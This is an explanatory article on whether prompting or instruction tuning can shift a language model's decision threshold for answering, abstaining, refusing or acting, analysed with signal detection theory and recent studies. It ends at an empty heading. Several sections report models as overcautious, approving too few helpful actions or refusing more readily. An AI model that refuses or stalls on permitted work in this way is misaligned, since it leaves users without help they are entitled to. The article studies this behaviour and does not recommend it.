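# Instruction tuning and the limits of moving a model's decision threshold by prompting

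## What is a decision threshold, and what would it mean to move it?

A decision threshold is the amount of evidence a decision maker needs to take an action instead of its alternative. A doctor treats a patient when the test results look bad enough, and a spam filter moves a message to the junk folder when it looks enough like spam. Language models face many such choices, including whether to answer a question or say they do not know, comply with a request or refuse it, and carry out a step or hand it to a person.

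People who deploy these models usually try to set the threshold with written instructions such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" or "when in doubt, refuse". Studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to contradict each other on whether such instructions work. Interpreting them requires some background on how models produce answers and how psychologists distinguish caution from competence.

### From a prompt to an answer

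A language model takes in text and puts out probabilities for what comes next. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a compact account of the steps. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position. Through a mechanism called attention, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not on later ones. The final state at the last position yields a score s for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

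p(token i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The software then picks a token, either the likeliest one (greedy decoding) or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process. When a model has to reply "Yes" or "No", a single step can determine the answer. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, called the log-odds, is then the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". If it is above zero, greedy decoding picks "Yes". A prompt can affect this kind of decision only by changing those two scores.

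Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a model to predict text from an enormous corpus. This produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as learning the distribution of language in that corpus. This stage does not reward following instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives an example of a base model that treats an instruction as text to complete. Asked to list the causes of a war, such a model may well continue with a second exam question, because exam papers often list one question after another.

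Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions and pair each with a target response. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) explains, but the text is now a request followed by a good reply.

The next step in many recipes is preference optimization, which trains on prompts paired with one preferred and one rejected response. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. The language model is then trained to score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty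 for drifting too far from where it started. For mathematics and code, developers can skip the human rankings and reward answers that pass a program's check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*Large Language Models* (2026) points out that instruction tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its computation, while learning from the prompt does not. Post-training therefore leaves a model with some default threshold, and Laubrock found that it can also change how well the model's answers separate one kind of case from another. A prompt has to move the threshold from that default by feeding different input to the same weights.

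### Telling a moved threshold from better evidence

Suppose a model refuses more harmful requests after someone adds a line to its instructions. It may have become better at recognising harm, or it may now refuse more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and perception researchers developed in the early 1950s, distinguishes these two possibilities. It assumes that each case produces a noisy amount of evidence, which the decision maker compares with a criterion.

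A spam filter shows how the measurement works. Call it a hit when the filter flags a spam message and a false alarm when it flags good mail. H is the share of spam that the filter flags, and FA is the share of good mail that it flags. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from spam and the average evidence from good mail. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two averages. When c is 0, the filter has no bias. When c is positive, the filter needs stronger evidence before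 it flags a message. *Threshold and Bias*, an online tutorial from decidables, calls this a conservative bias. A negative c is a liberal bias.

A filter might flag 80% of spam and 20% of good mail. If its owner tells it to flag only when sure, those rates might fall to 60% and 8%. By comparison, a filter with better evidence might flag 90% of spam and 10% of good mail.

| Filter | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c | Correct, if half the mail is spam |
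|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Told to flag only when sure | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.25 | −1.41 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 76% |
| Better evidence | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |

The instruction barely changed d′ but moved c by more than half a standard deviation. The filter still distinguishes spam from good mail about as well as before, but it now blocks fewer good messages and lets more spam through. Anyone who looked only at percent correct would conclude that the instruction had made the filter worse. Wixted warns against this reading because percent correct mixes discriminability with response bias, as does any other single score that doesn't account for the criterion's position.

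The formulas require both rates, the share of spam flagged and the share of good mail flagged. The filter would look worse if we tested it only on spam, where the rate fell from 80% to 60%, and better if we tested it only on good mail, where the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Wixted calls testing items from only one state of the world a "surprisingly common mistake", and a safety test that contains only harmful requests is an example of it.

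In an example from research on human memory, Wixted imagines one person who studies three lists of faces and takes three tests, each with a different instruction. The person is told to call a face "old" only when sure, to call it "new" only when sure, or to divide the answers evenly. Hits and false alarms rise and fall together across the tests, while d′ stays the same. A prompt that only made a model more cautious would produce the same pattern.

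In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply the scheme to refusals. They treat unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the positive response, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. A lower c therefore means the model refuses more readily. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation. The requests stayed the same, so a difference in their difficulty could not be mistaken for a change in threshold.

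Their experiment is similar to a prompt ablation, but more elaborate. A prompt ablation adds, removes or changes one part of a prompt and holds the rest fixed. In the simplest kind, researchers add a single line. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer, then added an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer or abstain. The abstention rate hardly changed. This result is hard to interpret, because the behaviour may be immovable, the experiment may have been too weak to show a shift, or the added line may have given the model nothing it could use.

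The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence from both kinds of case follows normal curves with the same spread. Suppose the evidence from spam instead has a standard deviation 1.67 times that of good mail. When the filter flags 80% of spam and 20% of good mail, the formula gives a d′ of 1.68. If the threshold is raised until the filter flags only 8% of good mail, it flags 69% of spam, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.91. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the apparent gain comes entirely from the wrong assumption.

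Researchers check for unequal spreads by plotting z(H) against z(FA) as the threshold varies. Equal spreads give a line of slope 1, and the imagined filter gives 0.6. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three small language models, so small changes in d′ between prompts are somewhat suspect. Computing discriminability from the area under the whole curve of hits against false alarms, as Laubrock does, avoids the problem. This method requires graded evidence for every item but no particular threshold.

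Extreme rates also make c hard to measure. A model that refuses all of 25 unsafe requests has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Analysts then substitute a slightly smaller number; one common rule, 1 − 0.5/N, gives 0.98 here. With this correction c can be calculated, but the correction adds no information. If a model gives the same reply to nearly everything, c is already close to its limit and can show little further shift in the threshold.

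### Where the threshold should sit

So far nothing has determined whether the cautious filter is better than the original. That depends on what its errors cost.

Let p be the probability that a model's answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

which reaches zero when p = L/(1 + L). Above that value answering pays, and below it abstaining does. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 100 at 0.99. With no penalty at all the threshold is 0, so guessing always pays. This is the complaint that Kalai and colleagues make about most benchmarks for language models: they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and so reward bluffing.

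Their remedy is to write the threshold t into the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, since mistakes cost t/(1 − t) points. Putting L = t/(1 − t) into the formula gives back t, so the two halves of the instruction agree: a threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with 3, and 0.9 with 9. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 beside 0.75. That is a slip, and a prompt that copied it would contradict itself, because a penalty of 2 implies a threshold of two thirds.)

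*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a more recent wording of the rule, which rewards abstention directly. Abstaining earns t, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The expected score for answering is then p, so the model should answer when p exceeds t. This is equivalent to the penalty version, because subtracting t from all three payoffs and dividing by 1 − t turns one into the other. Moon traces the principle of answering only above a probability that depends on the payoffs to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on optimal rejection.

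Handing a task to a person works the same way. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assigns a loss of 0 to a correct action, 1 to a handover (for somebody's time), and R to a wrong action. If the action has probability p of being correct, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)R. Acting is better when this is below 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/R. If an error is 4 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 0.75.

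A cost ratio of 4 and a penalty of 3 points call for the same behaviour, because relative to handing over, a correct action saves 1 unit and a wrong one loses 3. A model that responded only to the size of the number in the prompt, and not to what the number represents, would treat the two instructions differently.

High stakes can call for a lower threshold for acting, if failing to act is the worse error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the medical version of the rule from decision analysis, which sets the threshold for treating a patient at harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is the damage from treating someone healthy and benefit is the gain from treating someone ill. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20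 times as bad as missing a case, it rises to 20/21, or about 95%.

The criterion c can be converted into a penalty for errors. The condition p ≥ L/(1 + L) means that the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), must be at least L. Under the equal-variance assumption, evidence at the threshold is exp(c × d′) times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. For the cautious spam filter, this ratio is exp(0.58 × 1.66), or about 2.6. If half the mail is spam, the filter flags a message once the odds of spam reach 2.6 to 1, a probability of 0.72. The instruction "Flag only when sure" therefore had the same effect as a penalty of 2.6 points for each good message flagged. Under the same penalty, the filter with better evidence should use a c of only 0.37. Two models can thus weigh errors identically and have different criteria, so comparing c between models of unequal discriminability is a poor way to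 tell which one is more careful.

These derivations all use the probability of being right, which a model may estimate poorly. Moon's definition of threshold compliance allows for this by counting a model as compliant if it answers whenever its *own* estimate of that probability is above t, and abstains otherwise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If a model overrates its chances by 15 percentage points and applies a threshold of 0.75, it starts acting when its true chance is 0.60, so it loses points even though it complies. Bad scores under a stated rule are therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the rule.

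Nobody can observe a model's own probability directly, so Moon tests what compliance would imply if that probability stayed the same across prompts. As the threshold t rises, a compliant model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) cannot increase, and the model cannot answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Passing both checks proves little by itself, since a model that always abstains also passes them.

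### Three meanings of "internal threshold"

None of this requires a model to contain a threshold. Cacioli describes the mapping from signal detection theory to language models as "functional, not literal", meaning that the theory splits performance into useful parts whatever the network does internally. Researchers still refer to a model's internal or implicit threshold, and they mean quite different things by it.

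Most often they infer the threshold from choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first put multiple-choice questions to models with no option to abstain, and recorded the confidence behind each answer. They then asked the same questions with abstention allowed and fitted a logistic curve, with σ as the S-shaped logistic function:

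Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model's probability of answering crosses one half. The steepness of the curve separately measures how sharply the model switches from abstaining to answering. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimate a similar threshold for handovers. They tell the model how accurate a prediction rule is, fit a straight line to the handover rate, and find the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. A threshold in this sense is a property of the fitted line, and for two of their eight models it lies above 100%, an accuracy no rule can have.

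A prompt moves the inferred threshold if it changes the level of confidence at which the model switches from abstaining to answering. More abstention alone does not show this, because a prompt could also flatten the curve relating confidence to answering, or lower the model's confidence on every question. If researchers measured confidence beforehand, under a different prompt, a general loss of confidence would look exactly like a raised threshold.

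Other researchers read the threshold from the log-odds of two answers. Laubrock asked models whether a text came from a human or an AI and took the log probability of "KI" (German for AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. The threshold on this scale is always zero, because the more likely word is taken as the answer. A prompt can therefore change only the log-odds of the texts, not the threshold itself. If it shifts all the texts by the same amount, the criterion c changes but discriminability doesn't. If it shifts the AI texts more than the human ones, discriminability changes as well.

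With log-odds, we can sometimes calculate from theory how large the shift should be. Telling a judge that 80% of the texts are AI-written, instead of 20%, should raise the log-odds that each text is AI-written by ln 16, or 2.77. Log-odds also show effects that are too small to change an answer, as when a prompt raises an item from −5 to −3. *RBCorr* (2026) also shifts the log-odds, but without a prompt. It adds a correction term to the log probabilities of the answers so that the model no longer favours one of them across a balanced set of questions.

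The measure means little when the model is likely to say something else entirely, and Laubrock excluded from the main comparisons any condition in which the two answer words together received less than 30% of the probability. The log-odds between "answer" and "abstain" are also a different quantity from the log-odds of being right. If a model followed a penalty of L, the log-odds between "answer" and "abstain" would cross zero where the log-odds of being right reached ln L. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should move that crossing by 2.2.

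In the most demanding sense, a decision threshold is located in the network's activations, its internal states. Finding one requires changing the activations as well as observing them. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and, separately, over 25 low-confidence questions. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations while it worked on new questions. The model abstained less when pushed towards high confidence and more when pushed the other way. They attributed this effect mainly to a change in confidence, and less to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

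They located confidence, which is one side of the comparison. They make no claim about how a network implements the other side, the threshold, which may not exist as a separate stored number. To move the threshold, a prompt would have to change that number if it exists, or otherwise change how later layers turn confidence into a reply.

Liu and colleagues examined one set of decisions in all of these ways. They gave four models descriptions of 768 patients, asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was HIGH or LOW, and stated how much worse one error was than the other, using 11 ratios and three phrasings. A single pass through the model yielded the choice, the log-odds of HIGH over LOW, and the internal states. In every model, a simple linear classifier could recover from the internal states which error had been described as worse. This is expected in the early layers, since the prompts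 differ in wording, but the information persisted to the layers where the decision formed.

Making a missed case costlier should push the log-odds towards HIGH, and making a false alarm costlier should push them towards LOW. But when the stated cost rose from 2 to 20 times, both shifts went the right way in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Liu and colleagues conclude that "representation is not use". Even if researchers can read the stated cost out of a network, they still have to show that it changed the decision.

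## Do language models have an internal threshold?

Fitting a threshold to a model's choices does not show that the model has one, because almost any mixture of answers and abstentions yields a curve that crosses one half somewhere. The evidence would be stronger if confidence measured in advance predicted which questions a model declines, and if changing that confidence changed the choice. Kumaran and colleagues looked for both in a four-phase experiment. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and told each model to reply with a single digit instead of reasoning aloud.

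### Confidence predicts which questions a model declines

In phase 1, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had four options, and the models could not abstain. Accuracy ranged from 55% for Gemma to 68% for DeepSeek.

The researchers defined a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. The raw probabilities were too high, so they divided the model's scores by a constant before applying the softmax formula. They used another 1,000 questions to find the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy. The constant ranged from 4.1 for GPT-4o to 29.3 for DeepSeek.

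Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt stated no threshold, but it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and added "It's better to be safe than sorry". The thresholds from this phase therefore describe each model under a prompt that encouraged caution.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in phase 1 helped predict which questions it would decline, with 10 extra points of confidence making an abstention about 12 points less likely. Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict abstention from the question's difficulty, wording and topic, and from how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. In a regression with all of these predictors, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of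 any other.

The other models showed a similar pattern, with very different thresholds:

| Model | Abstained | Implicit threshold | Rise in confidence that takes abstention from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 57 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 51 points |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 61 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 50 points |

The last column comes from the slopes of the published curves. A model that applied a sharp threshold to this measure of confidence would switch from abstaining to answering within a few points, but these models take at least 50 points. Either they apply the threshold loosely, or the measured confidence is only a rough guide to what the decision depends on.

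GPT-4o's 77% threshold is also doubtful. In the regression with confidence alone, the published coefficients give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The 77% comes from a fit that adds question difficulty, but difficulty barely changed the fit, so it can hardly explain the 21-point gap. The other three thresholds do follow from their published coefficients.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of the questions. They understandably left it out of the analysis, since 40 abstentions provide little data for a regression. But this means the agreement among the remaining four was found only in models that abstained often enough to be included. Llama might have had a very low threshold, or it might have largely ignored the fifth option.

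### Changing the activations changes the choice

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause, such as some feature of the questions. In phase 3, the researchers therefore intervened on Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to its activations on 500 other questions.

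Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The effect peaked at layer 31, around the middle of the network. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if the model was attempting questions it knew less about.

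The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the mechanisms that might produce it. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change of policy, meaning that the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence. The share attributed to the probability shift rose to 71.0% when they controlled for difficulty.

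This is good evidence that something in the activations before the answer causes abstention, but weaker evidence that the cause is confidence. The researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions by ranking them on the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction they added may therefore include a direct push for or against the abstain option.

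The mediation analysis has the same problem. Gemma always gave the most likely digit, so it abstained exactly when the digit 5, the abstain option, had a higher probability than the top real answer. The researchers measured the "confidence" route as the change in the gap between those two probabilities. Any intervention that made 5 less likely would have counted as a rise in confidence, even if the model's estimate of being right had not changed.

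### A number in the prompt moves the crossing

The Phase 4 prompt gave the model an explicit threshold, T, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. It told the model to estimate silently the probability that its answer was right, and to answer if this was above T. Otherwise, the model was to give the digit 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for help.

All four models abstained more as T rose. For GPT-4o, accuracy on the answered questions went up by roughly 1.1 percentage points for every 10 points of threshold. To see how closely the models followed the number, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a rule for the stated threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

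T₅₀ = scale × confidence + shift

If a model followed the instruction exactly and its own estimate matched the measured confidence, it would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.

| Model | Scale | Shift | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |

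Changing the confidence threshold stated in the prompt affected how often GPT-4o abstained, but GPT-4o did not apply the threshold as instructed. When it was 80% confident and the stated threshold was 60%, it should have answered, but it was more likely to abstain. The fitted line also implies that it would usually abstain below about 54% confidence, even with a stated threshold of zero.

The T₅₀ values in the table leave out the fit's question-difficulty term, which amounts to assuming the hardest possible question and makes DeepSeek look almost compliant. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients put T₅₀ near 96%, so it would often answer when the instruction told it not to. Its curve is also so shallow that, on a given question, raising the stated threshold from 0 to 100 would not be enough to take its abstention rate from 20% to 80%.

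Gemma needed a different prompt. With GPT-4o's wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the effect of the threshold was not statistically significant. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at that threshold. Gemma's results therefore show that it can follow a stated threshold, but not that it will do so however a user words the prompt.

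Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stating a threshold changes the model's abstention policy but leaves its underlying confidence largely unchanged. Their main reason is that confidence measured in phase 1 still predicted abstention in phase 4. But they measured that confidence before the model had seen any threshold, so the instruction could not have altered it.

They also measured confidence during phase 4, as the highest probability among the four real answers. Its correlation with abstention was −0.91, compared with only 0.11 for the stated threshold. They interpret this to mean that the model had already applied the threshold by then, and the probabilities reflected its decision. The instruction could also have lowered the model's confidence directly, and these measurements can't show which explanation is right.

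### Where the threshold sits by default

Kumaran and colleagues' thresholds lie on each model's own scale of confidence, which makes models hard to compare. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, put 44 open models on a common scale. Their test, FLIPACT, describes an object or person in some abnormal state and asks whether using a particular tool would be "a wise choice". A fixed rule computes the evidence. It gives the state a whole number v, where 0 is normal, and the tool a number m for how far it moves the state. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

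ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The correct answer is Yes if ΔU is above zero. For a person who is very hot (v = 2), an ice bath (m = −2) scores +2 and a blanket (m = +1) scores −1. For a person who is only slightly hot (v = 1), the ice bath overshoots and scores 0, so the correct answer is No. Many of the 1,880 questions come in pairs that combine the same tool with two different states and have opposite answers, so knowing what a tool is for is not enough to answer both correctly.

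Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a measures discriminability. The criterion τ is the score at which the curve crosses one half. When τ is positive, the model outputs Yes less often than it should under the rule.

Many models discriminated too poorly, or gave the same Yes or No answer too often, for τ to mean much. Of the 39 models run without a reasoning mode, 21 had a criterion that the researchers could measure well and that lay within the range of the scores, and 18 of those 21 were too reluctant to act. The median model approved 47% of the helpful actions and 15% of the harmful ones.

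"Too reluctant" here means more reluctant than the rule, and Dong and colleagues did not test any people. One question asks about using a rivet gun on a joint that is "very loose and coming apart". The rule's answer is Yes, but a careful person might hesitate because rivets are permanent. Language models also labelled the direction and strength of each tool. Errors in the strength labels are unlikely to explain the reluctance, because when the researchers added such errors on purpose, the measured criteria moved towards acting.

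The default can change from one release to the next. Mistral-Small-24B, in its January 2025 release, had a criterion of +2.18. The June 2025 release, which is the same size, came out at −1.10. Their accuracies were close, at 61% and 64%. Half of the questions have the answer Yes, so it is possible to work out the rest from the published scores:

| Release | Approved when the answer was Yes | Approved when the answer was No | d′ | c |
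|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 44% | 22% | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| June 2025 | 76% | 48% | 0.76 | −0.33 |

The releases differ modestly in discriminability and much more in how readily they answer Yes. An instruction to act more readily would move the January release closer to the rule and the June release further from it. A team that tuned its prompt on the January release and then upgraded to the June release could be correcting a bias that the new release doesn't have.

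A model's size is a poor predictor of its default threshold. Criteria tend to fall towards zero as models grow within a family, but there is no such relationship when all the models are taken together. Part of the fall within families is an artefact. Dong and colleagues found that τ is almost exactly proportional to c divided by d′, so a model that gets better at telling the cases apart will have a smaller τ even if c stays the same.

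### A threshold or a liking for "No"?

Qwen3-32B had a criterion of +0.14, close to neutral, while Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model of similar size, had a criterion of +2.68. The threshold seems to have changed with the new release, as in other cases, but a model can also score as reluctant simply because it prefers the word "No".

To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed the question. They asked, for instance, "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" now meant approving the tool's use. A model that requires strong evidence before acting should still tend not to act, and so should often answer "Yes", while a model that is simply biased toward the word "No" should now appear to favor acting.

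Let τ_d be the threshold on the evidence and b the preference for "No", both in units of the evidence score. The preference makes a model look more reluctant under the original wording and less reluctant under the reversed one:

τ (original) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed) = τ_d − b

The average of the two criteria is then τ_d, and half their difference is b. In this experiment Qwen3.5-27B had a criterion of +3.07 under the original wording and an average of −3.41 under three reversed wordings. That gives a threshold of −0.17 and a preference for "No" of 3.24, so nearly all of its apparent reluctance came from the word. Gemma 2 27B went from +2.50 to about +3.10, which gives a threshold of 2.80 and almost no preference. (The scores only run from −3 to 3, so criteria beyond that range are extrapolations and mainly their sign is informative.)

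Of the 16 models in this experiment, four behaved like Qwen3.5-27B: the three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B. Seven stayed reluctant under all three reversed wordings. Dong and colleagues also count the remaining five as reluctant, based on the averages, but those cases are less clear because either the model's criterion changed sign under one of the reversed wordings or at least one reversed wording gave no usable fit.

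The researchers also tested JEV, a closed model from TypeSafe AI that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. JEV produces no text, so it can't favor one answer word over another, but it was still reluctant, with a criterion of +1.35. This shows that reluctance can arise without a preference for the word "No", at least in one model.

A separate check replaced "a wise choice" with five other phrasings, such as whether the tool was "appropriate" or whether the model "would recommend" it. The criterion stayed positive in at least 15 of the 16 models with each phrasing, and the models kept roughly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.96. The median criterion fell by between 0.08 and 0.87, depending on the phrase. So the reluctance does not depend on the word "wise", but its size depends partly on the wording. The check couldn't have exposed a preference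 for "No", because "Yes" meant approval in all five phrasings and a model with that preference would look reluctant in each.

### One quantity or several?

Suppose a model did compare the evidence score with a threshold of about 2. It would approve few actions that scored +1 and many that scored +3. The median approval rates in FLIPACT look quite different:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
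|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

Approval jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. A step function, with one approval rate for harmful actions and another for the rest, predicted new answers about as well as the smooth curve did. The smooth curve was reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models. In 9 of the 21, the approval rate never reached 50% at any score, so τ is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, even though the data never do. The January release of Mistral-Small has a τ of +2.18, which reflects how seldom it approves helpful actions rather than any particular change at that score. Dong and colleagues therefore use τ only for its sign and for ranking models.

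The flat rates rule out a threshold on the scale that the researchers built, but models may still have a threshold of another kind. The questions convey the size of a problem only through words such as "slightly" or "dangerously", and the strength of a tool only through its name. A model may register little more than whether a tool works in the right direction, and then compare that noisy impression with its own threshold. The conclusion that most models are reluctant still holds, because computing c directly from hits and false alarms also supports it.

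If each model had one general threshold for acting, a model that was reluctant in FLIPACT should be reluctant elsewhere. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models on four other benchmarks, which test decisions such as whether to call a software tool or whether a problem contains enough information to solve. Discriminability carried over to three of them, with correlations of about 0.7. The criterion mostly failed to carry over, with correlations close to zero on two benchmarks, 0.19 on a third and 0.51 on the last, which fell to 0.21 when three unusual models were excluded. The 18 models had fairly similar criteria, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and shifts the researchers induced by altering a model's weights did carry over to other tasks. Even so, a model's default criterion on one task poorly predicts its default on another.

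The threshold also depends on the available options. On When2Call, a benchmark about calling software tools, JEV strongly favored calling when it judged only whether a call was warranted (c = −1.15). When it could choose between calling, asking the user for details and declining, c moved to +0.02. In many of the cases where it had wrongly approved a call, it preferred to ask a question when it could, so a threshold measured between two options can miss a preference for a third.

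A fitted criterion can move even when nothing inside the network has changed. Cacioli varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks among likely tokens, while keeping the weights the same. Across 168,000 trials, both the criterion and discriminability shifted steadily with temperature.

Kumaran and colleagues' own data also count against the idea that models make a single internal comparison with a threshold. They calculated each model's confidence from probabilities and, in a separate step, asked the model to rate its answer on a ten-point verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were worse than the calculated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, adding either measure to a regression that already included the other improved the prediction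 of abstention. Neither measure therefore fully captures whatever the models compare with a threshold.

Gemma's activations helped to predict which questions it would later decline, even after accounting for both kinds of confidence. The researchers recorded the activations in phase 1, just before the answer, when the model had no option to abstain. The predictions scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar test for predicting whether the answer was right scored 0.51, so the extra information was not hidden knowledge of correctness. Controlling for difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the four options hardly reduced the 0.77, and the researchers do not know what the remaining signal represents.

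## What does instruction tuning change?

Default thresholds differ between models, even between two releases of the same size, so post-training is a natural place to look for their origin. How post-training can affect a threshold depends first on what each stage rewards.

### What the training rewards

During instruction tuning, developers adjust the weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the example reply)

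Over many examples, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each reply occurs. If the people who wrote the examples replied "I don't know" to 30% of the questions of some kind, and the model can't distinguish those questions from the rest, it minimizes the loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.3, whatever threshold a later prompt states. The writers abstained when they didn't know the answer themselves, and they couldn't see what the model had learned. When a writer correctly answers an obscure question about something the model hasn't learned, the example trains the model to answer anyway.

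Preference optimization works with comparisons. Imagine that the raters' choices amount to a score of r_c for a correct answer, r_a for an abstention and r_w for a wrong answer. A model that maximised its expected score would answer when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

p > (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_w)

If raters score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0.2 and a wrong answer −1, the threshold for answering is 0.6. Preferences can therefore teach a model a threshold, but only one, which is built into the weights. It stays at 0.6 whether the prompt asks for 50% or 90% confidence, unless the raters also saw such prompts and changed their preferences to match. An automatic check that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as most benchmarks do, sets the threshold at zero.

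To learn the rule "answer only if p exceeds t", a model would need training on questions posed under several values of t, with target replies that depend on p, its own chance of being right. Moon built such data for an experiment, but ordinary example answers and preference pairs don't provide it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known account of what post-training does is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. They held that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users.

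In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Developers can adapt a pre-trained model to complex tasks by training it on a few examples, by updating a few of its parameters, or with a well-designed prompt alone. They also object that nobody has defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely, so it is unclear whether the three findings have a common cause. Critics have used these loose terms to attack the hypothesis.

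The vagueness matters for decision thresholds, because a habit of abstaining could count as either a capability or a format. With signal detection theory, we can ask more precisely whether post-training changes how well a model's answers separate two kinds of case, or only where the model draws the line between them.

### Judging who wrote a text

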